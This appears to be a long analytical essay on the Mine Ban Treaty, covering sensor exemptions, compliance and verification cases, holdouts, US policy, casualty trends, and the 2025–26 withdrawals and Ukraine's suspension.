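The convention does not apply to mines. Suppose that a rocket releases eight submunitions that all meet the five conditions. The rocket is exempt if each submunition searches for a vehicle as it falls and strikes it. But if the submunitions land and wait for a person to approach, they are anti-personnel mines, which the Mine Ban Treaty prohibits however good their sensors are and however reliably they destroy themselves.

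Much of this difference comes from the delay between a weapon's release and its triggering. A falling submunition selects a target within moments, over an area the gunner has just chosen, so the gunner can know something about who is there. A mine may be triggered months later, when the soldiers have gone and farmers have come back. Better sensing helps more with weapons that hit too wide an area than with weapons that remain in place too long.

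The two treaties also concern different targets. The cluster munitions exemption refers to an "object", and some military vehicles have a distinctive shape, heat or sound. The Mine Ban Treaty concerns people, and a sensor cannot establish a person's legal status by measuring weight or heat.

Practical politics probably mattered too. Australia's proposed exemption failed at Oslo in part because no existing weapon qualified for it. By the Dublin conference, sensor-guided artillery shells such as Germany's SMArt 155 were already in service, so negotiators were deciding whether to ban weapons that some of their countries owned.

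Sensors still matter under the Mine Ban Treaty. An anti-vehicle mine can be permitted if its sensor reliably prevents people from setting it off, but a mine meant to fire at people is banned whatever sensor it uses.

### Could better sensors make anti-vehicle mines more lawful?

Sauer argues that they could, since anti-tank mines are legal and already strike without a human choosing the moment. The imagined successor to the PARM, with its extra sensors and remote off-switch, would distinguish targets better and be easier to clear. Sauer writes that the Baltic states, Finland and Poland are planning defensive lines with networked mines that their owners can switch off remotely, and that some mines now reaching the market resemble this imagined successor.

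This is a good argument for preferring the new mine to the old one. It does not establish that the new mine is safe enough, and Sauer leaves open whether a false-alarm rate of one in a million would do, or whether it should be one in 10 million. Much depends on the traffic. Suppose that 1,000 civilian vehicles a day drive past a line of 100 active mines, and that each mine has a one-in-a-million chance of firing at each vehicle. The expected number of mistaken firings is

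1,000 × 100 × 0.000001 = 0.1 a day,

or one every ten days. With a rate of one in 10 million, it would be one every 100 days. Closing the road or switching the mines off when no attack is likely could therefore save more civilians than a tenfold improvement in the software.

The off-switch needs a working radio link, and Sauer asks whether a mine that loses contact should disable itself. If it stays live, its owners can no longer call off an attack, and it becomes an ordinary mine with a better sensor. If it shuts down, an enemy who can jam the signal can drive through the minefield, so an army that expects jamming has a strong reason to keep its mines live.

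## How is compliance with the mine ban checked?

The Mine Ban Treaty has no inspectors and no permanent body that can rule on a violation. Governments report on themselves once a year. A government that suspects another of a violation can demand an explanation and, if enough governments vote for it, an investigation on the ground. Most of the public evidence that parties have used mines comes from researchers outside this system, many of them working for the groups that campaigned for the ban.

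### Why mines are hard to inspect

Arms inspectors do best with objects that are large, few and difficult to make, and mines are none of these. Satellites can count missile silos, and uranium enrichment needs equipment that few companies sell. But ten thousand mines of half a kilogram each weigh five tonnes, so one lorry can carry them and one shed can hold them. If an army with 200 depots hid its mines in one, inspectors who searched ten at random would have a 5 per cent chance of finding them.

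Production is also hard to monitor, because mines can be made in small workshops that satellite images don't reveal. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) lists Colombia, Egypt, Gaza, India, Myanmar and Yemen as places where armed groups have recently made victim-activated mines. It also cites social media posts from Ukraine suggesting that companies and individuals there are making anti-personnel mines.

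Laying mines is harder to hide than keeping a stockpile, which may never be discovered. A mine on a path sooner or later injures someone, who goes to a hospital and whose relatives and neighbours talk about it.

### The dispute in 1997

At the Bonn meeting in April 1997, Germany favoured detailed verification. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect that month, offered a model. Its permanent organisation routinely inspects declared sites and can inspect a suspect site at short notice if a member asks. According to Maslen and Herby, some governments at the meeting thought verification was essential to an effective treaty, while others saw the agreement as humanitarian and cared most about a clear prohibition. Mexico belonged to the second group. Most of the law of war has no inspectors, and an inspectorate for the mine ban would have cost money that donors could spend on clearing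 mines.

The compromise included no routine inspections and allowed visits to a suspected violator only after a vote or at that state's invitation. Those who had wanted stronger checks thought this left too much to politics, since nothing would happen until one government was willing to accuse another in front of the rest.

The treaty could not expose a secret stockpile, and routine inspections probably would not have either, unless somebody told the inspectors where to look. A permanent inspectorate would have been more useful after a specific allegation, because it could have sent people to the site within days, before the evidence deteriorated and without waiting for a majority of states to agree.

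### What governments declare

Article 7 requires each new party to report to the UN Secretary-General within 180 days, and then by 30 April every year. The party must declare the types and numbers of mines in its stockpile, its progress in destroying them, the location of mined areas, the mines it keeps for training and the laws it has passed. The Kingdom of Cambodia's *Updated Information Provided in Accordance with Article 7, Paragraph 2* (2026), for example, was submitted on the day of the deadline. It opens by describing the country's law against mines and reporting that Cambodia has cleared more than 3,500 square kilometres.

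Article 7 does not require governments to report whether they laid any mines during the year. The closest requirement is to report when the mines in mined areas were laid, "to the extent possible". Nobody audits the figures, either. So far, 94 parties to the treaty have declared that they finished destroying their stockpiles, more than 55 million mines in all. That is a large achievement, but outsiders have to rely on the governments' own reports for much of it.

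The reports work well for problems that a government is willing to admit. Shortly before its deadline of 1 June 2010, Ukraine told the other parties that it would not finish destroying its stockpile in time. Most of the mines were PFM-1s, small Soviet-designed plastic mines filled with liquid explosive. Nobody can safely take them apart, and burning them gives off toxic gases, so they need a special incinerator. Belarus had the same type and missed its deadline in 2008, but finished in 2017 with European money and equipment. Ukraine had destroyed some of its stock but still had more than 3 million mines when Russia invaded in 2022.

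Greece has been in breach even longer, since 1 March 2008. It began sending mines to Croatia for destruction in 2024, but the shipments stopped the following year. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Intersessional meetings Programme* (2026), the agenda for the parties' June 2026 meeting, scheduled Greece and Ukraine to report on their overdue stockpiles, with a requested limit of five minutes per update. Both breaches were known from the first day, but neither country has finished destroying its stockpile, 18 years after Greece's breach began and 16 years after Ukraine's.

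### Mines kept for training

Article 3 lets a party keep some live mines to develop and teach ways of detecting, clearing and destroying them. The number must not exceed "the minimum number absolutely necessary", but each government decides what that number is. During the Oslo negotiations, delegates spoke of hundreds or thousands of mines, not tens of thousands.

According to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, 62 parties kept mines under this rule. Bangladesh and Finland each held more than 12,000, and another 21 states held more than 1,000 each. Together, these 23 states therefore had at least 45,000 live mines. That is far too few for a long war, but even 12,000 mines would cover a good deal of border.

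Training uses up mines, so a government that reports keeping the same number for training year after year is probably just storing them. The annual reports let outsiders notice this, but the treaty gives them no way to make the government explain or reduce its total. Finland has since left the treaty, so the treaty no longer limits what it does with the mines it kept for training.

Angola, which still has minefields to clear, got rid of its last 511 training mines in 2024. This suggests that even a heavily mined country may not need a permanent stock of them. The programme for June 2026 included a panel on alternatives to live mines.

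### How one party can challenge another

Article 8 begins with a general promise to consult and cooperate. If that fails, it sets out a formal procedure:

1. The accusing state sends a request for clarification through the UN Secretary-General, with its evidence. The accused state has 28 days to answer.
2. If the answer is missing or unsatisfactory, the accuser can take the matter to the next meeting of the parties. It can also propose a special meeting, which needs the support of a third of them, or 54 of the present 162. In the meantime, either side can ask the Secretary-General to use his "good offices", which means acting as an informal go-between.
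3. The meeting decides whether to go further. A majority of those present and voting can authorise a fact-finding mission of up to nine experts. The accused state can also invite a mission at any time, without a vote.
4. The mission gives at least 72 hours' notice and may stay for up to 14 days, with no more than seven at any one site. The accused state must open the relevant places to it, but may restrict access to protect sensitive equipment or constitutional rights.
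5. After the mission reports, the meeting can ask the accused state to put things right by a certain date. If the parties cannot agree by consensus, this takes a two-thirds vote.

Three days is ample time to move a hidden stock of mines but not to clear a minefield, so the procedure is better suited to allegations of use than to allegations of hidden stocks. It carries no penalty, although the meeting can suggest further steps under international law.

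The treaty leaves the punishment of individuals to national courts. Article 9 requires each party to prevent and suppress violations by anyone under its jurisdiction, including through criminal penalties. By the campaign's count, more than 50 parties have not passed suitable laws. Even a good law is a weak check on a government's own army, because the prosecutors usually answer to the same government.

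In 2014 the parties added a Committee on Cooperative Compliance, a small group of member states that talks to governments suspected of breaking the ban but cannot compel them to answer. The committee's observations for 2025 (Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention, 2025) describe its work as "a cooperative dialogue" and record a letter of 17 March reminding all 164 parties of the importance of reporting. The programme for June 2026 invited states with "alleged or known non-compliance" to give an update but did not name them. It did name Greece and Ukraine in the session on stockpiles. Discretion may make accused governments more willing to talk, but it also keeps the pressure on them low.

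### Landmine Monitor

The campaign set up its own monitoring project, Landmine Monitor, in June 1998, before the treaty took effect. Williams writes in UNODA's history that the campaign was the first civil society group to act as a treaty's de facto monitor. The project has published a report every year since 1999. More than a dozen researchers cover over 30 countries, and a committee drawn from five organisations, including Human Rights Watch, reviews the results.

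Landmine Monitor relies on public information and some field visits. It describes itself as neither "a technical verification system" nor "a formal inspection regime". It does not send researchers into war zones and cannot demand entry to a depot. Its coverage is likely to be thinnest where governments keep journalists and aid workers out, so a country that does not appear in its findings may have complied with the ban or may have hidden its violations.

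An organisation that campaigns for a ban has a reason to find violations, and perhaps also to make the treaty look successful. Several of the governments it monitors, including Germany and Norway, help to pay for the work. The United States does too, but not for the research on whether states obey the ban. The best evidence of the Monitor's care is that it grades its claims by how certain they are. Its 2025 edition reported "increasing indications" that Ukraine was using anti-personnel mines, on an unclear scale. The United Nations' summary of that edition mentioned devices that drones had apparently dropped. A year later, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), the Monitor concluded that Ukraine had used the mines.

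### How researchers establish use

Investigators usually start with the weapon. They identify its type from the casing, fuse and markings, and a lot number may connect it to a declared stockpile. If a rocket scattered the mines, its empty body shows how they arrived and sometimes from which direction. Because armies capture, buy and inherit one another's mines, identifying the type narrows the list of suspects but doesn't establish who laid them.

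Wounds help to establish what exploded. A small blast mine typically destroys the foot that stepped on it, while a shell or a fragmentation mine causes a different pattern of injuries. Doctors can confirm how many such patients they treated and when, but wounds don't show how long a mine had been in the ground. The mine's condition is a better guide, since a clean casing in freshly dug soil suggests recent laying and a brittle one under tree roots does not. Photographs and videos can establish where a mine was if they show recognisable landmarks, but they are weaker proof of who put it there, because someone may have moved the mine or staged the scene. Written orders and official admissions are the best evidence of responsibility, but they are also the rarest.

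In November 2013 the office of Yemen's prime minister acknowledged a violation of the mine ban treaty. Republican Guard troops had laid mines around their camps at Bani Jarmooz, near the capital, during the 2011 uprising against President Ali Abdullah Saleh. Journalists and Human Rights Watch brought the case to wide attention in the spring of 2013, after the mines had injured villagers.

Yemen had declared in 2002 that its stockpile was gone. Either the declaration was wrong or the army had acquired more mines afterwards, and the annual reports had revealed neither. The government promised to investigate and to punish those responsible, but civil war soon followed and there is no public record of a conviction.

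Izium, a city in eastern Ukraine, was harder to investigate. Russian forces occupied it from the spring of 2022 until Ukraine recaptured it that September. Human Rights Watch sent researchers within weeks, and they interviewed more than 100 people, including victims, doctors and deminers. They documented PFM mines in nine areas and verified 11 civilian casualties. Health workers said they had treated nearly 50 civilians with mine injuries, about half of whom had lost a foot or part of a leg.

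Both armies had PFM mines, so the mine type did not show who had used them. Human Rights Watch relied instead on the locations. Russian troops had positions close to all nine areas, and an army has little reason to scatter mines on itself. In January 2023, Human Rights Watch concluded that Ukrainian forces appeared to have fired the mines in by rocket. The circumstantial case is strong, but it does not show which unit fired or who gave the order. Ukraine could answer those questions from its own records. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines Action Needed to Reinforce Ban* (2025) noted that the Ukrainian investigation was still open that December, more than three years after the events.

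### Thailand's complaint against Cambodia

The most serious test of Article 8 began in July 2025. Thailand and Cambodia, both parties to the treaty, dispute parts of their border. Mines injured Thai soldiers there on 16 and 23 July, and Thailand accused Cambodia of having laid them recently. Fighting broke out on 24 July, and the same day Thailand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs told its ambassador in New York to request clarification through the Secretary-General under Article 8(2), apparently the first time any party had done so.

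Thailand then pursued the complaint through several channels. In a letter dated 22 August, Thailand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) submitted evidence on four incidents, including new ones on 9 and 12 August. The ministry's *Thailand presents evidence on Cambodia’s landmine use to UN Secretary-General* (2025) records a meeting with António Guterres six days later. The ministry also raised the matter with the president of the parties' next annual meeting under the first paragraph of Article 8, which concerns cooperation. The Nation's *Thailand submits evidence of Cambodian landmine use to Ottawa Convention committee* reported that Thailand had taken foreign envoys to the border province of Si Sa Ket to see evidence.

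Cambodia denied the allegations. Its mine authority argued in AKP's *Cambodia Reaffirms Ottawa Convention Commitments Amid Reports of Anti-Personnel Mines Along Border* (2026) that decades of earlier conflict had left the border contaminated and that Cambodia had laid no new mines. The two countries had a similar dispute in October 2008, when mines injured Thai soldiers near the Preah Vihear temple.

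Thailand's main evidence was PMN-2 mines found in good condition. Thailand says it has never held this Soviet-designed type, which makes the mines less likely to be Thai. But this does not prove that Cambodian soldiers laid them recently, because PMN-2s also remain from Cambodia's civil war. The condition of the mines and the soil around them is better evidence of when they were laid, and an independent expert could have assessed both in the first few weeks.

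Thailand's foreign minister, Sihasak, complained that Cambodia had not responded about the specific incidents, according to The Nation's *Sihasak slams Cambodia, saying its explanations are unacceptable over newly planted landmines*. At the December 2025 meeting of the treaty's parties, Thailand asked for the UN Secretary-General's good offices to help set up an independent fact-finding mission "in a timely manner".

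A year later there was still no independent finding. Cambodia again rejected the accusations at the next annual meeting, on 3 December 2026, according to *កម្ពុជា បដិសេធការចោទប្រកាន់ដដែលៗរបស់ថៃ* (2026), a report from the Cambodian news site CEN. Cambodia accused Thailand of acting as accuser, investigator and judge, and of choosing what outside observers could see. It said it was ready to cooperate with any mission under Article 8, which implies that none had yet done its work. Under the treaty, Cambodia could have invited a mission itself at any point in the previous 16 months.

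Cambodia also objected that Thailand had controlled the sites and the evidence for nearly a year or longer, which might have made the evidence unreliable. The objection has some force. It also exposes a weakness in the procedure, because an Article 8 mission has a right of access to places the accused state controls, but Thailand, the accuser, controls the ground where the mines went off. A mission would therefore need Thailand's consent to examine it. Thailand has asked for a mission and would presumably agree, but every month of delay makes the physical evidence easier to dispute.

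Landmine Monitor's 2026 edition found evidence of new use in the border region by "unconfirmed actors". Cambodia, which attributes the cases to old mines, stresses that such reports do not identify who laid the mines. Thailand can reply that the reports do not support Cambodia's explanation in every case.

The number of injured soldiers also cannot establish whether a country is complying with the ban. On 29 July 2026 a Thai soldier lost a foot during a survey in Sa Kaeo province, the thirteenth to lose a limb since May 2025, according to RANE's *Thailand and Cambodia Maintain an Uneasy Ceasefire* (2026). The Thai army called that explosion an accident.

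### What happens after a violation comes to light

The system is better at exposing violations than at ending them. Overdue stockpiles are known immediately because governments declare them. Field researchers have usually taken longer to document mine use, from a few months in Izium to about two years in Yemen, and in both places they relied on civilians who had already been hurt. The system is least able to detect secret stockpiles.

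Exposure has still had some effect. Yemen admitted what its troops had done and Ukraine opened an investigation, although the treaty set no penalty for refusing. Both governments wanted to remain in good standing with the other parties. That pressure has little effect on a government that thinks it is fighting for survival, and Ukraine has since declared that it is suspending the treaty during the war, which the campaign considers unlawful.

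Other parties could apply more pressure than they do. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines called their public reaction to the Ukrainian and Thai-Cambodian cases, and to the recent withdrawals, "relatively muted". Any party could have sent Ukraine a formal request for clarification about Izium, but apparently none did.

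## Why did some states stay outside the ban, and why are others leaving?

The Mine Ban Treaty has 162 parties, according to MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), which leaves 35 states outside it. Thirty never joined. The other five (Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland) left between December 2025 and February 2026. Most states outside the treaty that give a reason say their borders or enemies make the mines too useful to give up.

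### The holdouts' reasons

Each year the UN General Assembly votes on a resolution that urges all states to join the treaty. In December 2024, 173 states voted for it, 14 abstained and only Russia voted against. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines recorded explanations from seven states outside the treaty. India, Pakistan, South Korea, Iran, Egypt and Cuba said they supported the treaty's humanitarian aims but could not join because of their particular security needs. Egypt and Iran also objected that states had negotiated the treaty outside the UN. Singapore voted for the resolution, but argued that states have a right to acquire arms for self-defence and that a blanket ban might be counterproductive.

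South Korea has only an armistice with the North, and the United States tried to exempt its minefields from the ban in 1997. In April 2024 observers saw North Korean soldiers laying mines on the three roads through the demilitarised zone, and the work continued after accidental explosions had caused several casualties among the soldiers. The Korean Campaign to Ban Landmines reports that North Korea also mines its border with China to stop defectors and smugglers, so the likely victims there are North Koreans.

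India and Pakistan have fought several wars, and each would be reluctant to disarm first. India has an estimated 4 to 5 million anti-personnel mines and Pakistan about 6 million. India is modernising its stock. In late 2021 its army reportedly received the first of 700,000 new Nipun mines.

Russia once seemed more open to giving up anti-personnel mines. In 2004 its defence minister told parliament that the country had spent or would spend about $116 million on new munitions, including alternatives to these mines. But Russian engineers later developed new anti-personnel mines too. One of them, the POM-3, has a seismic sensor that its designers said in 2015 could tell soldiers from civilians by their footsteps. Since 2022 Russia has used at least 13 types of anti-personnel mine in Ukraine, in what the campaign calls the most widespread use of such mines in decades.

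China and Israel offered no explanation in 2024. China did not abstain, and has generally preferred the 1996 protocol, which lets armies keep mines for defence. Israel abstained, although it has stopped producing anti-personnel mines and has a formal moratorium on exporting them. It therefore seems more concerned with keeping existing minefields, such as those on the Golan Heights, than with making new mines.

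Iran's complaint about the negotiations is probably not its main reason for staying out. Several reports from 2024 and 2025 describe its Revolutionary Guards laying mines along the borders with Afghanistan and Pakistan, and its defence ministry advertises two types of mine for export.

Myanmar's army has used mines in a civil war every year since the campaign began reporting in 1999. Its opponents lay mines too, including large numbers captured from the army. The argument about borders fits Iran and North Korea fairly well, but much of the worst recent use has been inside Myanmar and in Ukraine, which Russia invaded.

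### American policy since 1992

Every American president since Bill Clinton has changed the policy on anti-personnel mines.

| Year | President | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | George H. W. Bush | Suspends exports |
| 1997–98 | Clinton | Refuses to sign the treaty; promises to give up the mines outside Korea by 2003 and to join by 2006 if alternatives exist |
| 2004 | George W. Bush | Drops the aim of joining; keeps mines that self-destruct |
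| 2014 | Obama | Ends production, and use outside Korea |
| 2020 | Trump | Allows self-destructing mines anywhere |
| 2022 | Biden | Restores the limit to Korea; bars production and exports |
| 2024 | Biden | Sends mines to Ukraine |
| 2025 | Trump | Cancels the limit to Korea again |

When Trump cancelled Obama's limits on landmines in January 2020, the White House said the limits could put American troops at "a severe disadvantage". The Pentagon promised to use only mines that would self-destruct within 30 days and had a back-up in case that failed. The Washington Times (2020) reported the Pentagon's claim that the chance of a mine staying active after its set period was 6 in a million. If that is right, 10,000 mines would leave an average of 0.06 active, whereas the 1996 protocol allows up to 10.

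That would be a very good result, but it depends on old mines. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, objected that the United States last produced them in 1997 and that their failure rates are now unpredictable. The figure also leaves out the danger the mines pose before they self-destruct.

Biden's 2022 policy promised that, outside Korea, the United States would not help anyone do what the treaty forbids. In November 2024 he broke that promise by approving anti-personnel mines for Ukraine, which was a party to the treaty and so could not lawfully acquire them. *U.S. to Supply Landmines to Ukraine* (Mutalov, 2024) reports that officials argued the mines would strengthen Ukraine's defences, and that the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, said the Ukrainians needed help to slow the Russian advance. Five days after the administration announced the transfer, the treaty's parties opened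 a review conference in Cambodia, where more than two dozen states expressed "deep concern". The administration announced a second transfer on 2 December but did not disclose the types or quantities.

Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, made the latest reversal in a memo he signed on 2 December 2025. According to the Daily Herald's *Hegseth reverses land mine policy to allow use of controversial weapon*, he called mines a "force multiplier" and sought to lift the geographic limits on their use. He also cancelled the rules implementing Biden's policy and ordered officials to recommend new ones within 90 days. Amnesty International USA urged the administration to reconsider, arguing that the change would erode the prohibition and make the United States and its partners less safe. The United States now has no ban on using the mines, according to FCNL, a Quaker lobbying group, although the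 1996 protocol still binds it.

US limits on use have been easy to reverse because they were presidential policy, which the next president can cancel without asking Congress. A state leaving the treaty has to give six months' notice and explain its reasons to every other party. So far, the reversals have changed the rules for American forces more than their actual use of mines. Their only known use of anti-personnel mines since the 1991 Gulf War was a single munition in Afghanistan in 2002.

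### Did the ban change what outsiders do?

The political scientist Adam Bower argued in *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017) that a treaty can change how states behave even if the strongest ones refuse to join. If enough members treat a weapon as illegitimate, outsiders begin to avoid it or feel they must justify it. Bower's most successful example is the mine ban. If the claim is right, outsiders should trade, make and use fewer mines than before, and some should forgo mines even when they would be useful.

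Trade fits the claim best. From its first report in 1999 until the American transfers of 2024, the campaign never conclusively documented one state supplying another with anti-personnel mines. Nine holdouts, including China, India, Pakistan and Russia, have at some point declared formal export moratoria. However, the trade had largely stopped by the mid-1990s, before the treaty existed, and the American moratorium dates from 1992. The treaty helped keep the trade from resuming, but campaigning before the treaty did more to stop it. Some mines still crossed borders. Iran claims to have stopped exporting in 1997, but deminers in Afghanistan later found hundreds of Iranian mines stamped 1999 and 2000.

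Production has also fallen. More than 50 states once made anti-personnel mines, and about 40 have stopped, including four outside the treaty (Egypt, Israel, Nepal and the United States). The campaign's 2025 list named 12 producers, all outside the treaty. Only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appeared to be actively making or developing mines. The other eight (China, Pakistan, Iran, North Korea, Vietnam, Singapore, Cuba and Armenia) were listed because they had not promised never to do so. South Korea's last known production was in 2011, but it is due to start mass-producing a new artillery-delivered mine in 2030 or 2031.

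The figures for stockpiles are much less reliable. The campaign estimated that holdouts had about 160 million anti-personnel mines in 1999 and may have fewer than 50 million now. It had once attributed 110 million to China alone, but in 2014 China said it had fewer than 5 million. That one change accounts for about 105 million of the apparent fall of 110 million. China may have destroyed most of its mines, or it may never have had so many. It may also have counted a canister that scatters many mines as a single mine. Of the remaining mines, Russia has an estimated 26.5 million and the United States 3 million.

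Use is the most demanding test. Between mid-2024 and October 2025, the campaign found new use by four of the 31 governments outside the treaty (Russia, Myanmar, Iran and North Korea). Most of the other 27 were at peace and had little reason to lay mines. Israel's restraint is more informative because it was fighting on several fronts. India and Pakistan also fought in May 2025, but only for a few days and mainly with aircraft, missiles and drones, for which mines are no substitute. When they expected a ground war in 2001–02, both mined their border heavily.

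Bower's claim therefore holds for trade, and reasonably well for production, but the norm has not restrained the states outside the treaty that rely most on mines in war. The pressure on states to justify the weapon may also be weakening. Holdouts usually say they share the treaty's aims, and no state voted against the annual resolution before 2023. Russia now opposes it outright, and Hegseth praised the mines' military value in his memo.

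### Casualties and the ending of wars

Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, and about 84 per cent of them were civilians, according to ABC News. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026) gives at least 1,955 dead and 4,930 injured. Common Dreams, quoting the campaign, put recorded casualties for 1999 to 2024 at 165,724, or almost 6,400 a year, so by these figures 2025 was worse than the average year since the treaty took effect.

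This does not mean that the ban has failed, because casualties follow wars more closely than treaties. The annual count fell below 4,000 in 2013, then more than doubled by 2016 as fighting spread in Syria, Yemen, Libya and elsewhere, although the treaty had not changed. Peace can also raise the number. Syria's casualties rose from 1,015 in 2024 to 1,602 in 2025, mainly because Syrians were returning to land that was still mined after the Assad government fell. Syria's rise accounts for about nine-tenths of the net worldwide increase of 650. Myanmar had the most casualties in both years, but its number fell from 2,029 to 1,891.

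The totals also include victims of unexploded shells and bombs, which the treaty does not cover. Factory-made anti-personnel mines caused about a quarter of the casualties in 2024. That figure is the most relevant, and it is discouraging because it had tripled since 2020 to its highest level since 2011.

A better measure of the treaty's effect is what its members did because it required them to. They have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, as many as would be laid in 11 to 27 years at the estimated early-1990s rate of 2 to 5 million a year. The number of injuries this prevented is unknown, because many of the mines belonged to countries that were not going to fight.

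The treaty's effect on clearance is harder to separate from the effect of peace, because deminers can rarely work until the fighting stops. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that 32 parties have now cleared all their known minefields, most recently Croatia in March 2026. The wars in Mozambique and Croatia would have ended without the treaty, but it added a deadline and gave donors a reason to pay. Worldwide funding for mine action reached $1.07 billion in 2024. Deadlines have not been enough, though. Of the 32 parties that still had a deadline in 2025, 26 had been working on clearance for at least 20 years.

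The campaign counted at least 57 contaminated states and other areas in its 2025 report, compared with 99 contaminated states in 1999. The United Nations counted at least 58 in June 2026, according to Euronews' *At least 58 states and territories contaminated by landmines, UN says* (2026). The campaign's latest figure is at least 65, but it includes suspected as well as confirmed contamination, so some of the increase may come from the counting method. In 2025 deminers cleared 163 square kilometres and destroyed 115,000 anti-personnel mines, according to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026).

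### Pledges by armed groups

Only states can join the treaty, but at least 70 armed groups have promised since 1997 to stop using anti-personnel mines. Forty-eight of them signed a pledge drawn up by Geneva Call, a Swiss organisation that negotiates with such groups, and most of the others made their own declarations. The ban therefore seems to influence armed groups as well as governments, because a rebel group that wants recognition has a reason to accept rules that most states follow.

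The promises last only as long as the groups and agreements behind them. In Myanmar, eight groups agreed to stop planting mines in a 2015 ceasefire with the government, but that commitment appears to have lapsed since the 2021 coup. Colombia's largest rebel group, the FARC, gave up mines in a peace accord, but dissidents who rejected it were responsible for 708 of the 1,007 incidents of mine use that the government recorded in 2024. The campaign found no new pledges by any group between January 2024 and October 2025.

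### Five withdrawals

On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the treaty. They said military threats to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly, and that their armed forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice" about new weapons. Finland's prime minister announced similar plans on 1 April. He said Finland faced no immediate military threat but wanted to be able to prepare for changes in its security.

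| State | Withdrawal took effect | Gave notice |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania | 27 December 2025 | 27 June 2025 |
| Finland | 10 January 2026 | 10 July 2025 |
| Poland | 20 February 2026 | 20 August 2025 |

The military case resembles the one Clinton made for Korea. Mines might delay an invader until reinforcements arrive, and they are cheap enough for a small country with a long border. Finland's border with Russia is more than 1,300 kilometres long. Russia is not bound by the treaty and uses anti-personnel mines freely, so Finland would have been giving up a weapon that its most likely enemy keeps.

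Some of the strongest arguments against leaving had already come from the countries' own armed forces. In January 2024, Latvia's military reviewed whether to leave the ban and advised against it. Its commander, Leonīds Kalniņš, said that more modern weapons could do the job as well or better, that mines do little against mechanised infantry, and that guarding minefields around the clock would take many soldiers in peacetime. The Estonian commander, Andrus Merilo, told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that Estonia could defend itself without leaving. The Finnish Defence Forces wrote in 2022 that they did not regard anti-personnel mines as a critical capability.

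Merilo judged only that Estonia did not need to leave at that time, and a government may reasonably prepare for a worse future than its generals face today. But the ministers made their recommendation only three months later, and in their statement they cited a changed security situation without showing what the mines would add. Finland's government did carry out a review but has not published it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether military planners changed their minds or politicians overruled them.

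Other critics worried more about the treaty than about Baltic defence. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said that the withdrawals could weaken the protection of civilians. Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the ICRC, warned that a global consensus was "starting to fracture" and rejected the idea of a safe mine. At least 22 parties expressed concern, as did the African states as a group. Austria asked the five withdrawing states to promise not to use, make or transfer the mines after leaving.

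Neither of the usual explanations of the ban's success fits the withdrawals well. If stigma were enough, these governments would have stayed, since all five had condemned Russia's mines and regularly voted for the resolution supporting the treaty. If states gave up the mines only because they had little military value, the opinions of the Latvian and Estonian commanders should have had more influence. Fear of Russia explains the timing better than either. It also shows a limit to Bower's argument, because a norm may work without a great power only as long as its members do not expect that power to attack them.

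### Article 20 and Ukraine's suspension

Under Article 20, a party can leave on six months' notice, but if it is at war when the notice runs out, it stays bound until the war ends. It must send the notice to the other parties, the UN Secretary-General and the Security Council, with a full explanation of its reasons.

If Russia had attacked Estonia on 26 December 2025, the day before Estonia's withdrawal took effect, Estonia would have had to fight the whole war without anti-personnel mines. If the attack had come two days later, Estonia could have laid them at once. The clause prevents states from abandoning the ban in the middle of a war, as its drafters intended, but it also gives a state that fears war a reason to leave early, while it is still at peace and may never need the mines.

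Withdrawal would not have released Ukraine from the treaty because it was already at war. On 18 July 2025 it told the UN that it was suspending the treaty instead. According to the accompanying bill, the suspension would last until the war with Russia ended. The bill relied on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which lets a state leave or suspend some treaties after a fundamental change of circumstances. Ukraine said it had joined the mine ban relying on the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised not to use force against it. It argued that the Russian invasion had removed that basis.

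The campaign considers Ukraine's suspension unlawful. It argues that the treaty forbids the mines "under any circumstances", allows no reservations and plainly applies in wartime, so a war cannot be a change that its parties failed to foresee. It also argues that Article 73 of the Vienna Convention stops states from using the change-of-circumstances rule during armed conflict. This second argument is weaker, because Article 73 only leaves open questions that arise from the outbreak of hostilities, so other rules of law must settle them.

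Article 20 provides a better objection. The drafters considered what should happen when a state at war wants to be free of the ban, and decided that it must wait. If such a state could suspend the treaty instead, that rule would have no effect. Ukraine's conduct also weakens its case. It did not claim that circumstances had changed when Russia seized Crimea in 2014 or launched the full invasion in 2022, and in June 2025 it was still telling the other parties that it was complying. Human Rights Watch reported that several states have formally objected to the suspension.

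Ukraine's complaint is still serious, because the treaty binds Ukraine but not its attacker. The 1907 convention on sea mines applied only when every belligerent was a party, and a similar rule would have released Ukraine. But under that rule, the ban would protect nobody in a war against a state that hadn't joined.

### What has followed

Finland, Lithuania and Poland said before leaving that they would start producing anti-personnel mines, and Polish officials have discussed a million landmines for the borders with Belarus and Russia. Estonia and Latvia have said they intend to acquire stocks. None of the five is on the campaign's 2026 list of governments that used the mines, so the withdrawals have not yet put more mines in the ground.

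Ukraine is on that list, and private groups there have found a cheap way to make the weapon. In December 2024 one group asked on social media for money to 3D-print 10,000 small anti-personnel mines for drones to drop. It said the mines would have no self-destruct mechanism. Another post describes a printed mine with a lid that collapses underfoot and pushes a bolt against a battery, which completes the circuit and sets off the charge. In its official report for 2024, Ukraine still declared that it did not produce anti-personnel mines.

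The treaty has also gained members. The Marshall Islands and Tonga joined in 2025, the first states to do so since 2017, and Lebanon has followed. The two island states have said they have no stockpiles, so their membership changes little in practice. Lebanon's membership is more significant because it shows that a dangerous border does not always keep a country out. Lebanon has recently been at war, and it borders Israel and Syria, neither of which has joined.

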